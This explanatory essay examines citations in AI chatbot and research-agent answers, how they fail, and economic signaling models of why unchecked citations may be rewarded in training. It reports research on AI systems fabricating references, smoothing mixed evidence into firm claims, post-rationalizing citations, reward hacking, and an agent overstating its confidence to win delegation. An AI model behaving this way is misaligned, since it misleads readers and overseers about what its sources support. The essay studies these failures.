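# Unchecked citations in AI answers as cheap signals, and the incentives they create

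## What a citation in an AI answer promises, and how it can fail

A citation in an AI answer is a marker, usually a bracketed number or a small link, that ties a sentence to an outside source. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini add citations when they search the web. Deep research agents, which run many searches and return a long report, can add more than a hundred. All these products use a large language model, a program that trains on a large amount of text and then produces new text a fragment at a time. Such a model produces false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. Citations are partly a remedy for this, since a reader who doubts a sentence can follow the marker to the source and check.

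The remedy works only if somebody opens the source. But a citation that nobody checks may still win approval from readers, and from the people developers pay to compare answers, because it makes the answer seem better founded. Developers use such approval to steer training, so their systems could get better at looking sourced without getting better at being sourced. An answer is *evidence-backed* if it draws on its sources and they support it, and *evidence-shaped* if it looks evidence-backed, whether or not it is.

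### How a citation gets into an answer

A language model without a search tool can draw only on what training left in its numerical weights. It can still produce a reference because it saw a vast number of reference lists in training and can continue the pattern. The result is sometimes a real paper and sometimes an invented title with plausible authors and a plausible year. At least in research, citing from memory is now the less common approach. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers and counted 126 approaches that bring in outside documents and 25 that rely on the weights.

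Most citations in current chatbots come from search results. In Google's version for software developers, the model decides whether a search would help, issues the queries, writes an answer from the results and returns it with citations. A search typically returns a list of addresses with titles and short extracts, and the model can cite a page from its extract alone. The instructions for the research agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) give each extract a number and tell the model to tag every non-trivial claim with the numbers of the extracts that support it, and never to make up a number. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. On each platform, roughly 95 percent or more of the cited addresses had appeared in the search results.

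OpenAI lists searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page as separate actions for its web search tool. A citation is better supported when it rests on an opened page than on a two-line extract, but the marker looks the same in both cases. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that one current system opens only 19 percent of the pages it cites. When several agents divide the work, the one that writes may be even further removed from the source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a design in which the writer works from one-page notes by helper agents and a numbered list of the addresses they verified.

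A system can also write first and cite afterwards. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes this as the default in one commercial product: the model completes its answer, and only then maps citations onto parts of the text. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and writing from them.) The evidence is mixed on whether this order produces citations that support the text less well. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders, mostly on one small model. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94 percent for citation correctness but covered only 27 percent of the sources it should have cited, while citing afterwards scored 75 percent and covered 74 percent.

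Finally, a user may supply the documents. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits a supplied document into sentences and has the model output pointers to them, which software then turns into quoted passages. Anthropic notes that the feature is designed so that it cannot return a pointer to a document that nobody supplied. Engineering can therefore rule out this kind of failure, but the model may still point to the wrong sentence.

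### Existence, support and use

Three questions apply to any citation: does the source exist, does it support the claim, and did the system use it? They closely follow the definition in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which calls a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal influence on the statement. The first condition is too strict here, since a system can cite a real work from memory without retrieving it.

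An example with an invented town, Marlow Bay, shows how some of the three can hold without the others. Someone asks whether better street lighting makes roads safer, and the answer contains the sentence "New street lamps in Marlow Bay cut night-time collisions by 30 percent [1]." In the good case, [1] leads to a council review that compared streets with new lamps to the other streets over several years and found a 30 percent fall, and the system wrote its sentence from that review.

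Now suppose that the council never published a review. The citation has a plausible title and an address that looks like a council's, but neither the document nor the page exists. This is a *fabricated* citation, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filings that contained them. Fabrication is the easiest failure to catch, since clicking the link or searching for the title usually exposes it. A dead link proves little by itself, though, because councils move their web pages.

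Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish pages that had disappeared from addresses that were invented. Across ten models and agents, mostly from 2025, between 5 and 18 percent of cited addresses failed to load. Between 3 and 13 percent also had no archived copy and so had probably never existed. The method counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, which may inflate the figures somewhat. In the everyday chats that Amani and colleagues collected, invented addresses made up only 1 to 2 percent.

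Individual AI systems can differ widely from averages like these. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven deep research agents on finding older papers about how a heart-muscle protein binds calcium. Five of the agents invented no references. Of the 60 distinct citations from another, Qwen3.7-Plus, 27 named works that do not exist, 31 pointed to real papers but got details such as the authors or the year wrong, and 2 had no errors.

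Suppose the Marlow Bay review does exist. The link loads, the title fits, and the 30 percent figure is on page 14, but the review covers twelve streets, and collisions fell by 30 percent on one of them and hardly moved on the rest. This is an *unsupported* citation, in which the source is real but does not back the claim, or backs only a weaker one. A cruder version would link to a real council report about burglary. To catch the problem, a reader has to read page 14 and the pages around it, and a technical source may require training that the reader lacks. In research reports, the problem takes a form that Singha Roy and colleagues call *smoothing*, where a system turns mixed findings from several sources into one firm conclusion. By their scoring, which relies on an automated judge, each of seven systems materially smoothed at least 22 percent of its main claims on each of four sets of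 questions.

In the last variant, the review exists and reports a 30 percent fall across the whole town, which matches the answer. But the model generated the sentence from its weights, and the system attached the review because it looked like a good match. A reader who checks the source will find the citation *supported*. Wallat and colleagues call this behaviour post-rationalization and stress that its output can be identical to that of a faithful citation. The procedure is still faulty, because it gives good results only when the sentence happens to be true and the document happens to agree with it. If the weights had held an outdated figure, the system could have attached the same review to it.

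Reading the output can't show whether a system used its source, so researchers alter the input and check what changes in the output. In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a small open model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of that answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, left the Ledger passage where it was, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode. On three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 9 to 15 percent of cited sentences. On a fourth set, drawn from the wider web, it moved for 3 percent.

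Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported as much as 57 percent for a much larger model. They counted only the answers in which the planted words reappeared, but Khan and Bhuyan show that the words usually reappear even when nothing has been planted. The later, lower figures come from a better-designed study, though that study also used a different model. The test shows only that a few matching words can move a citation, not where the original answer came from.

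### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. It can then continue almost any document, including bad ones. Developers then shape how it answers questions through further stages, together called *post-training*, some of which use human approval.

The process starts when the model produces two answers to the same question. A paid annotator with written guidelines and limited time may pick the better one, or an ordinary user may vote for it inside the product or on a public comparison site. Often another language model, called an *automated judge*, makes the choice instead. The accumulated choices are called *preference data*.

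Training will generate far more answers than people can compare, so developers fit a second model to imitate the choices. This *reward model* takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual recipe borrows a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores *r*:

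P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The main model is then tuned. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods leave out the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the pairs, which also pushes the main model toward the kinds of answers that were preferred.

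In the Marlow Bay example, one answer gives the 30 percent figure with its [1]. The other describes a fall in collisions on one street and a change across the town that was too small to be sure of, and has no link. An annotator with two minutes picks the first. The preference data contains the two answers and the annotator's choice, but not page 14 of the council review. If enough choices go this way, the reward model will give higher scores to bracketed numbers and firm figures, and tuning will produce more of both.

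In the bad outcome, called *reward hacking*, a model scores well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure was meant to capture. A milder outcome is easy to confuse with it. If the reward doesn't depend on whether sources support claims, support may stay the same while the answers improve in other ways. Khan and Bhuyan found something like this under a different reward. They compared their base model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers but not honest citing. The agents' citations followed planted words about as often as the base model's did, and the study was large enough to detect a shift of around seven percentage points. That training did not use human approval, so the result does not test the present worry, but it is a reason not to assume that a property decays merely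 because it isn't rewarded. Support would decay only if training rewarded something else that crowded it out.

### The argument in four links

The case that approval breeds evidence-shaped answers can be put as a chain:

1. Citations raise approval.
2. Readers seldom check them.
3. The look of support costs less to produce than support.
4. Training selects for what wins approval.

Concerns about unchecked citations are older than most of the AI products that provide them. In the opinion piece *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) urged that language models should name their sources, but warned that a citation makes people readier to trust a text and that users will probably not check every one. They based both warnings on earlier work about how people treat references, none of it about AI answers.

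Different kinds of evidence bear on each link. Experiments can test whether citations raise approval by changing the citations and keeping the text the same. Preference votes also bear on this and record choices in something closer to normal use, but length, tone and accuracy vary along with the citations. Click records and surveys provide evidence of how often readers check. A click is only a stand-in, since *checking* means opening the source and comparing it with the claim, and people can open a page without making the comparison.

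The claim about cost rests first on economic theory, which distinguishes a *costly signal*, which people believe because low-quality senders find it harder to produce, from a *cheap signal*, which anyone can send about as easily as anyone else. Audits of deployed systems measure how often citations look like support but don't back up the claims they are attached to, though audits can't explain why this happens. Only a training study, in which researchers tune a model on approval and measure how well its citations support its claims before and after, can show that selection for approval caused the mismatch. Court cases and publishing scandals are a poor guide to how common the problem is, but they show what happens where somebody checks and false citations carry a penalty.

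The steps in this argument also depend on one another. If annotators opened the sources before voting, citations could raise approval without doing harm, because only supported citations would earn it. Even rare checking might be enough if producers faced a heavy penalty when a false citation was discovered. The difference in effort between producing a sound citation and a false one can also change. A feature that can cite only supplied documents ensures that every cited source exists, but it takes as much work as before to make sure the source supports the claim.

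None of this requires a model to intend to deceive anyone. "Hacking" and "post-rationalization" are technical terms, though both suggest a motive, and selection needs only answers that differ and a score that favours some of them. The little that researchers know about how models cite is consistent with this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran a small open model on simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activity from one run into the other to see what made a citation appear or disappear. Much depended on whether a name in the question matched a name in the document. The model's internal state at the point where it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences. At least in this small model, the decision to cite seems partly separate from the production of the answer, so a model can add a citation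 that misleads readers without lying.

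## Signaling theory: when a citation carries information

For more than fifty years, economists have studied how one party can convince another of something the other cannot see. Their models have a *sender*, who knows how good a worker, a product or a claim is, and a *receiver*, who must decide how far to trust it. For a citation, the sender is the AI system together with the developer that trains it, the receiver is the reader, and the hidden fact is whether the source backs the sentence. Economists look for an *equilibrium*, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour and the receiver's beliefs match what senders do. An AI system can fit the role of sender without having plans, because training keeps whatever wins approval.

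Economists have models for four reasons a citation could be informative: it is harder to produce for a bad answer, the developer wants the reader to be right, a false one would always be caught, or somebody might check it. The last model fits citations best, but the others help explain why references came to deserve trust and how they could lose it.

### Signals that cost bad senders more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell before hiring whether an applicant's work will be worth 1 or 2. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, but *y* units of it cost less productive applicants *y*, in money, time and effort, and more productive applicants *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold then raises an applicant's wage by 1. Less productive applicants won't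 do it if *y\** is above 1, and more productive applicants will if *y\*/2* is below 1, which means *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and experience confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive.

More generally, if a unit of the signal costs *a*<sub>bad</sub> to bad senders and *a*<sub>good</sub> to good ones, and the gain from passing as good is 1, a threshold separates them when

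1/*a*<sub>bad</sub> < *y\** < 1/*a*<sub>good</sub>

Such a threshold can exist only if the signal costs good senders less than bad ones. If it costs everyone the same, everyone faces the same choice and makes it the same way.

References in scholarly writing probably met this condition fairly well. An author who had read the literature could add a reference in seconds, while one who had not would first have to find something plausible. Language models make it very easy to find something plausible.

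Suppose readers give one extra unit of approval to an answer they think is well researched, and they think this of any answer with at least *n\** citations. A careful system has already read its sources, so it loses only 0.05 units for each citation it adds. A careless system's loss depends on how hard it is to find a source that looks right.

| Careless system's cost per citation | Thresholds that separate the two systems | Lowest usable threshold | What the careful system then pays |
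|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | between 10 and 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 0.07 | between 14.3 and 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 0.06 | between 16.7 and 20 | 17 | 0.85 |
| 0.052 | between 19.2 and 20 | none | – |
| 0.05 | none | none | – |

If each citation costs a careless system 0.10, eleven cost it 1.10, which is more than the 1 it would gain, so it doesn't provide them. At 0.06 each, eleven cost only 0.66, and readers have to require seventeen to distinguish a careful system from a careless one. At 0.052, no whole number of citations works, because nineteen cost the careless system slightly less than it gains and twenty leave the careful system with no gain. The signal fails even though each citation still costs the careless system slightly more than the careful one. Spence made the same point about education that is available only in large units.

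The signal weakens when the ratio of the two systems' costs shrinks. Low cost alone does not destroy it. If both costs fell by a factor of ten, to 0.01 and 0.005, any threshold between 100 and 200 citations would still separate the systems, though readers would have to count the citations.

The example also favors citations as signals, because it leaves out the cost of reading. In Spence's model, productivity is fixed before anyone studies, whereas a developer chooses how much its system reads. Opening ten pages and comparing them with a draft takes more computing than citing from ten short extracts, and a system that seldom opens the pages it cites avoids most of that expense. With reading included, the same citations cost more to produce with a careful system than with a careless one, so no threshold can separate the two.

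Useless signals can also persist. If employers assume that anyone without a certain education is a poor worker, everybody may get it, and employers learn nothing from it. Spence showed that this can happen even when education costs everyone the same. With equal numbers of good and bad applicants in the example above, it can happen at any threshold below 0.5. Citations could become similarly uninformative, with every system adding them because an answer without them would look worse.

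### What happened when AI made cover letters cheap

The online labour market Freelancer.com provides a field test of a signal that AI made easy to produce. Employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a proposal that serves as a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to score how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job posts. Before such models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals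 that workers wrote with the platform's own AI tool, the better tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate what employers lose without the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a Spence-style model to the earlier data and simulated the market without written proposals. In the simulation, which assumes that the signal disappears completely, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The total economic loss was small, about 1 percent, partly because workers no longer spent time writing and partly because the less able workers hired instead tended to have lower costs of doing the job.

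Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on the same platform from January to September 2023. That April, Freelancer.com gave workers on certain paid plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter with one click, and employers could not see who had used it. Access to the tool made letters better tailored, and the workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most. In the terms of the table above, the bad sender's cost moved toward the good sender's. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting the applicant) fell by 52 percent. The drop came within the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired in the same field. Employers turned to work histories instead, and the correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which is based on past jobs, rose by 22 percent.

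The 52 percent figure compares the periods before and after the tool's launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, so the tool may not account for the whole fall. The fall also appeared in letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers could not tell which letters were written with it. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages. This is compatible with the simulated losses, because real employers still had some letters worth reading and could look at reputations. But reputation may be a poor substitute, since in Galdin and Silbert's estimates, everything employers could observe about workers apart from the proposals explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

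*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a company that sells the writing assistance. As in the worked example, when imitation gets easier, stronger applicants must produce more to stand out. The extra work can outweigh the time that AI saves, even if employers still identify the stronger applicants correctly. If standing out isn't worth the effort, strong and weak applicants may send the same letter. The model also includes evidence that is harder for AI to imitate, such as a supervised work trial. More capacity for such trials can leave employers with less information, because the seller may respond by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. This result depends on the seller's choice of customers and prices, which has no close counterpart in a chatbot that adds citations to every user's answers.

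Citations otherwise resemble cover letters in how they lost value as signals. People learned to rely on them when they took work to produce, AI removed most of that work, and the finished text does not show how it was produced. But employers get feedback that readers may not. Employers on Freelancer.com pay for a job, see whether the worker finishes it, and often hire again, and the experienced ones adjusted most. A reader who relies on an unsupported citation may never find out. In Spence's model, employers revise their beliefs as they observe the workers they hire, so without such observations a mistaken belief can persist. Readers could therefore go on trusting citations long after citations have stopped meaning much, which is worse than what happened with cover letters.

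Another difference is that the same AI system writes both good and bad sentences. Readers may want to know which system is more careful, but they mostly want to know which claims to believe. A citation helps them decide this only if well-founded claims are easier to cite than doubtful ones. For a system that attaches the closest search result to every sentence, both are equally easy to cite. However, a reader can check a claim by opening its source, while an employer can't check an applicant's ability by opening a cover letter.

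### Claims that cost nothing

A free claim may be informative even if nobody can verify it. Economists call such claims *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that whether cheap talk is informative depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests align. In their model, the sender knows a number and wants the receiver to act as if it were somewhat different. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range containing the number.

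*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) uses the standard worked version of the model, in which the hidden number *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Here, *t* represents how well a source supports a claim. The reader wants to place exactly *t* of trust in the claim, and the sender wants the reader to place *t* + *b*, where *b* measures the conflict between them. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the trust the reader places and the amount that side wants.

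When *b* is 0.1, the sender cannot credibly report exact values of *t*, because it would gain by adding 0.1 to each. It can credibly say "weak" when *t* is below 0.3 and "strong" when *t* is above 0.3. The reader responds to "weak" with a trust of 0.15 and to "strong" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When *t* is exactly 0.3, the sender would like a trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers "weak" when *t* is lower and "strong" when *t* is higher.

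The boundary lies at 0.5 − 2*b*, so the sender uses "weak" less often as the conflict, *b*, grows. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the reader has no reason to listen. At *b* = 0, the sender can report the exact number and the reader can believe it.

A company that builds a research tool for its own staff is close to this friendly case, because it loses money when the staff act on false claims. The tool's citations could be informative even if nobody opened them. A system trained on the approval of people who don't check citations is closer to the hostile case. Their approval rises with their trust whether or not the source supports the claim, so the system behaves like a sender that always wants more trust.

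Cheap talk leaves out the most useful property of a citation, though, which is that it tells the reader where to look.

### Claims nobody can fake

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, assumed instead that a seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can verify every statement afterwards at no cost. Suppose a seller has a closed box that might hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, so a seller cannot hide a low count by keeping quiet. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

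If readers knew that a system could cite only sources that exist and support its claims, they would infer that nothing backs an uncited sentence in an otherwise well-cited answer. Anthropic's citation feature for supplied documents guarantees only that the source exists. Grossman's examples show how much depends on what buyers can verify. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might first have to teach the patient medicine. Checking that a source exists is like weighing the diamond, while checking that a technical paper supports a particular claim can be much more like judging the doctor's research.

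When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman suggests that a seller can guarantee something buyers will notice, such as a car not breaking down. This works because bad cars break down more often. A developer could likewise compensate users for every dead link, but working links would be weak evidence that the sources support the answer's claims, since a link works equally well whether or not its source supports the claim.

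Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result about silence using a model of a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad, so the salesman hides nothing. Milgrom then supposed that the salesman has many facts and that the buyer can take in only a few. In one equilibrium, the salesman presents the most favourable facts, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact shown.

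Readers of a cited answer may not be so careful. An answer about Marlow Bay could correctly report that collisions fell by 30 percent on one street, cite the council review, and leave out the eleven other streets. Somebody who checked the citation would find that the review supported the sentence, but the answer would still mislead. To draw the right conclusion, a reader would have to know that the system had more evidence and ask why it left that evidence out. In Milgrom's basic model, the buyer can verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything, but a reader can't easily check what search results an AI system left out.

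### The chance of a check times the penalty

Kartik's model falls between models in which a sender can fake a claim without loss and models in which nobody can fake one. The sender can exaggerate, but loses more the larger the exaggeration. That loss can come from a random check followed by a penalty, as when a tax office audits a small share of returns. This model describes citations better than the others do, because readers may or may not check a citation, and the sender's loss from a false one depends on what happens when they do.

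Suppose that readers check with probability *p*, and that a sender they catch pays *F* times the square of its exaggeration. The expected cost of lying then has a strength of *k* = *pF*. In the version with *t* between 0 and 1, Kartik shows that the sender's claims tell the reader nothing if

*b* ≥ *k* + 1/4

With a conflict of *b* = 0.5, cheap talk would carry no information, but claims become informative once *pF*, the probability of a check times the penalty, exceeds 0.25. If readers check one claim in ten, *F* must exceed 2.5, and if they check one in a thousand, it must exceed 250. (A penalty of 1 equals the sender's loss when the reader's trust falls one full point short of what the sender wants.) Rare checks can therefore be enough if the penalty is severe, but frequent checks achieve little if there is no penalty. A user who finds a bad citation and closes the window imposes little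 penalty, while an annotator who finds one penalizes it by marking the answer down.

The penalty also has to reach the sender. If a court fines a lawyer for citing a case that a chatbot invented, the fine affects the developer only if customers leave or training changes.

In Kartik's equilibrium, almost every sender exaggerates somewhat. Receivers expect this and discount what they hear, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than it was. Claims also can't go past the top of the scale, so the best senders and the fairly good ones make the same claim. By Kartik's formula, when *k* equals *b*, at most the lowest 37 percent of senders can reveal exactly how good they are. When *k* is ten times *b*, the limit rises to 90 percent. An ordinary citation marker has no scale. A source that fully establishes a claim gets the same [1] as one that makes it slightly more likely, so even a sender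 with some reason to be honest cannot use the marker to express the difference.

The chance of detection also varies with the kind of failure. It is highest for fabricated citations, lower for unsupported ones, and zero when a system writes a sentence from its weights and then attaches a source that happens to agree with it. If the penalty is the same for all three, pressure from readers should reduce fabrication first and have much less effect on the other two.

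Kartik finds that trusting readers, who take every claim literally, can make exaggeration riskier for a sender that wants only a little more trust than it deserves. For example, a financial adviser may want a client to buy slightly more of a share but not to put all their savings into it, so the adviser has to be careful if the client believes everything. A sender that always wants more trust has no such reason for restraint and always does best by making the highest claim.

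These models assume that receivers understand the sender's incentives and are not fooled on average, which creates a difficulty for the argument about approval. If readers and annotators behaved like that, they would discount citations that nobody checks. Those citations would then stop raising approval, and training would do little to encourage them. The theory by itself therefore predicts that unchecked citations will become worthless. They can still win approval after that only if people keep giving them more credit than they deserve, which experiments would need to test.

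### Language models in the sender's place

Researchers have begun to put language models into games like these. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces one called MixTalk. One model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and another has to work out what is true. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver can verify. The receiver is allowed two to eight checks, depending on the version, and each check reduces its payoff. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and the sender is penalized if a check shows that it lied.

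Mahmud and colleagues tested the effect of the checks by changing the rules for one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed the checks and made claims free, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. When they gave the receiver the true value of everything the sender mentioned, fabrication almost stopped, but the sender left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's judgments were most accurate with full verification and least accurate with none. These results are consistent with both Kartik and Milgrom, and they suggest that better checking of citations could shift the problem toward what an answer omits. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the sender was told the rules in its instructions rather than learning them in training.

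In the smaller version of the main tournament, Kimi K2 Thinking did well as a sender by fabricating and exaggerating freely. This worked less well in the larger version, where receivers could make more checks and caught it more often. Kimi K2 Thinking was also among the weaker receivers, and the five models that were good at one role tended to be poor at the other. A developer that uses a language model to check citations therefore cannot assume that a model that writes convincing answers will also be good at detecting fabrications.

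The penalty in MixTalk is immediate, but in ordinary use a system is more likely to lose trust gradually. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines whether the fear of losing trust would keep a system honest. A user can either do a task or pay an AI agent to try it for less than it would cost to do it themselves. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. Some agents always report truthfully, and the rest report whatever will earn them the most in fees. The fee is the same whether the agent succeeds or fails, so the only punishment for a false report is that the user may not hire the agent again. The game has two rounds, and the user learns how a task turned out only after delegating it.

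Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting by the fee-seeking agents is never an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed that all reports were honest, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck. An agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation for honesty, and would have a reason to. If the agent cares enough about the current fee compared with later ones, its only best response is to report high confidence every time. The proof depends heavily on the agent being paid regardless of the outcome, so it would not carry over unchanged to a developer that lost money on failures, or to a system whose training penalised them.

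They also had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that such reports destroy 68 percent of what the user could gain from delegating. Most of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who understood the agent's incentives perfectly could not recover it. The experiment shows how one model responds to a game that rewards delegation, which is weaker evidence than showing that a model learned to overstate its confidence from training on approval.

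Like these confidence reports, a citation encourages the reader to rely on the answer. But a user in the game who delegates a task learns without effort whether it succeeded, while a reader who relies on a citation usually gets no such feedback, so reputation should restrain false citations even less than it restrains false confidence. Unlike the user in the game, though, the reader can open the source before deciding whether to believe the answer.

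## Credence goods and the cost of checking

Checking a cited source takes time and sometimes expertise. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished *search goods*, which buyers can judge before paying, from *experience goods*, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repairs are a typical case. If a garage replaces an engine and the car runs again, the owner still doesn't know whether a small adjustment would have been enough.

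As Dulleck and colleagues point out, economists have since used the term in two senses. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but notice whether their problem goes away, as with car repairs. In the second, buyers know what they want but would find it expensive to learn whether they got it, as with organic food. Citations are closer to the second, because readers know they want a source that backs the sentence but must do some work to find out whether they have one. The economics of repairs is still useful here because it deals with sellers who charge for work they haven't done.

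### The mechanic's old parts

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought earlier models of credence goods into one framework. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one. An expensive treatment fixes either problem, but a cheap treatment fixes only the minor one. An expert diagnoses the problem, chooses a treatment and charges for it. The expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a major problem (*undertreatment*), giving the expensive treatment for a minor one (*overtreatment*), or giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one (*overcharging*).

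An AI system similarly undertreats if it answers from a two-line extract when the question required reading a whole report. It overtreats if it produces a hundred-citation report when one page would have been enough. An unsupported citation resembles overcharging, because it suggests careful reading that never took place. Undertreatment is harder to notice in an AI answer than in a car repair, because an answer based on too little reading looks complete, while a customer whose car still won't start knows that the repair failed.

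Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if customers stay for treatment once they have a diagnosis, and if at least one of two safeguards exists. *Liability* means an expert cannot give the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one. *Verifiability* means an expert cannot charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one, because the customer can prove which one they received, even though they still can't tell which one they needed.

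Under liability, experts charge the same price for both treatments and gain nothing by giving the expensive one unnecessarily. Under verifiability, customers look for prices that earn the expert the same profit on either treatment. For example, if the treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, prices of 3 and 7 give a profit of 1 on either, so the expert has no reason to choose the wrong one. With neither safeguard, experts always give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they stay away unless they value a repair enough to risk paying for a treatment that works only if their problem is minor.

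Many chatbot providers charge a flat subscription fee or nothing. A flat price works well when providers are liable for inadequate service, but otherwise it gives them an incentive to do as little work as possible.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's article opens with the common advice to ask a mechanic to put any replaced part in the trunk of the car. A citation is a little like that old part, since it offers evidence of work the customer didn't watch. The advice helps only customers who can tell that the part came from their own car and is the one on the bill. Likewise, readers who can't follow a technical paper learn little from opening it.

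### Two ways to classify a cited answer

A cited answer is arguably a credence good, because many readers never learn whether its sources supported it. For example, a false sentence about street lamps in Marlow Bay might cause no visible trouble for years.

On the other hand, the source is often one click away, and the reader can inspect it before relying on the answer, just as shoppers inspect clothes before buying them. A cited answer could therefore be a search good that is tedious to inspect.

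Some answers are experience goods instead. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that resell answers from language models and can pay to verify them. A user who receives a false answer notices and leaves for good, so firms verify to protect their future income. They verify more when more users have a lot to lose from errors, as in law and medicine, and not at all if they place no value on future income. The model fits code that crashes when it is wrong better than it fits unsupported citations, because readers who never notice an unsupported citation have no reason to leave.

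The best way to classify a citation depends on what the reader wants to know. It is usually easy to check whether the source exists, but never easy to check whether the AI used it. Checking whether it supports the claim might take a specialist two minutes and a layperson a day. The model below gives a cost of checking above which readers do better never to check. Above that cost, a source works much like a credence good even if anyone can open it.

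### A checking game

Suppose a reader gains *v* from accepting a supported answer, loses *L* from accepting an unsupported one, and spends *c* to check. Checking always reveals whether an answer is supported. A share *s* of answers is unsupported, and the reader cannot tell which ones without checking.

| Reader's choice | If the answer is supported | If it is unsupported | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
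| Trust | *v* | −*L* | (1 − *s*)*v* − *sL* |
| Check | *v* − *c* | −*c* | (1 − *s*)*v* − *c* |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking is better than trusting if the average loss it prevents, *sL*, is more than *c*. It is better than ignoring the answer if the average gain from good answers, (1 − *s*)*v*, is more than *c*. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when

*c*/*L* < *s* < 1 − *c*/*v*

Readers do better to trust every answer when *s* is below this range and to ignore every answer when *s* is above it. The range disappears once *c* reaches *vL*/(*v* + *L*), and for any larger *c*, checking is not the best choice at any value of *s*.

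If *v* = 10, *L* = 20 and *c* = 2, checking is worthwhile when between 10 and 80 percent of answers are unsupported. If *c* is more than about 6.7, checking is never worthwhile.

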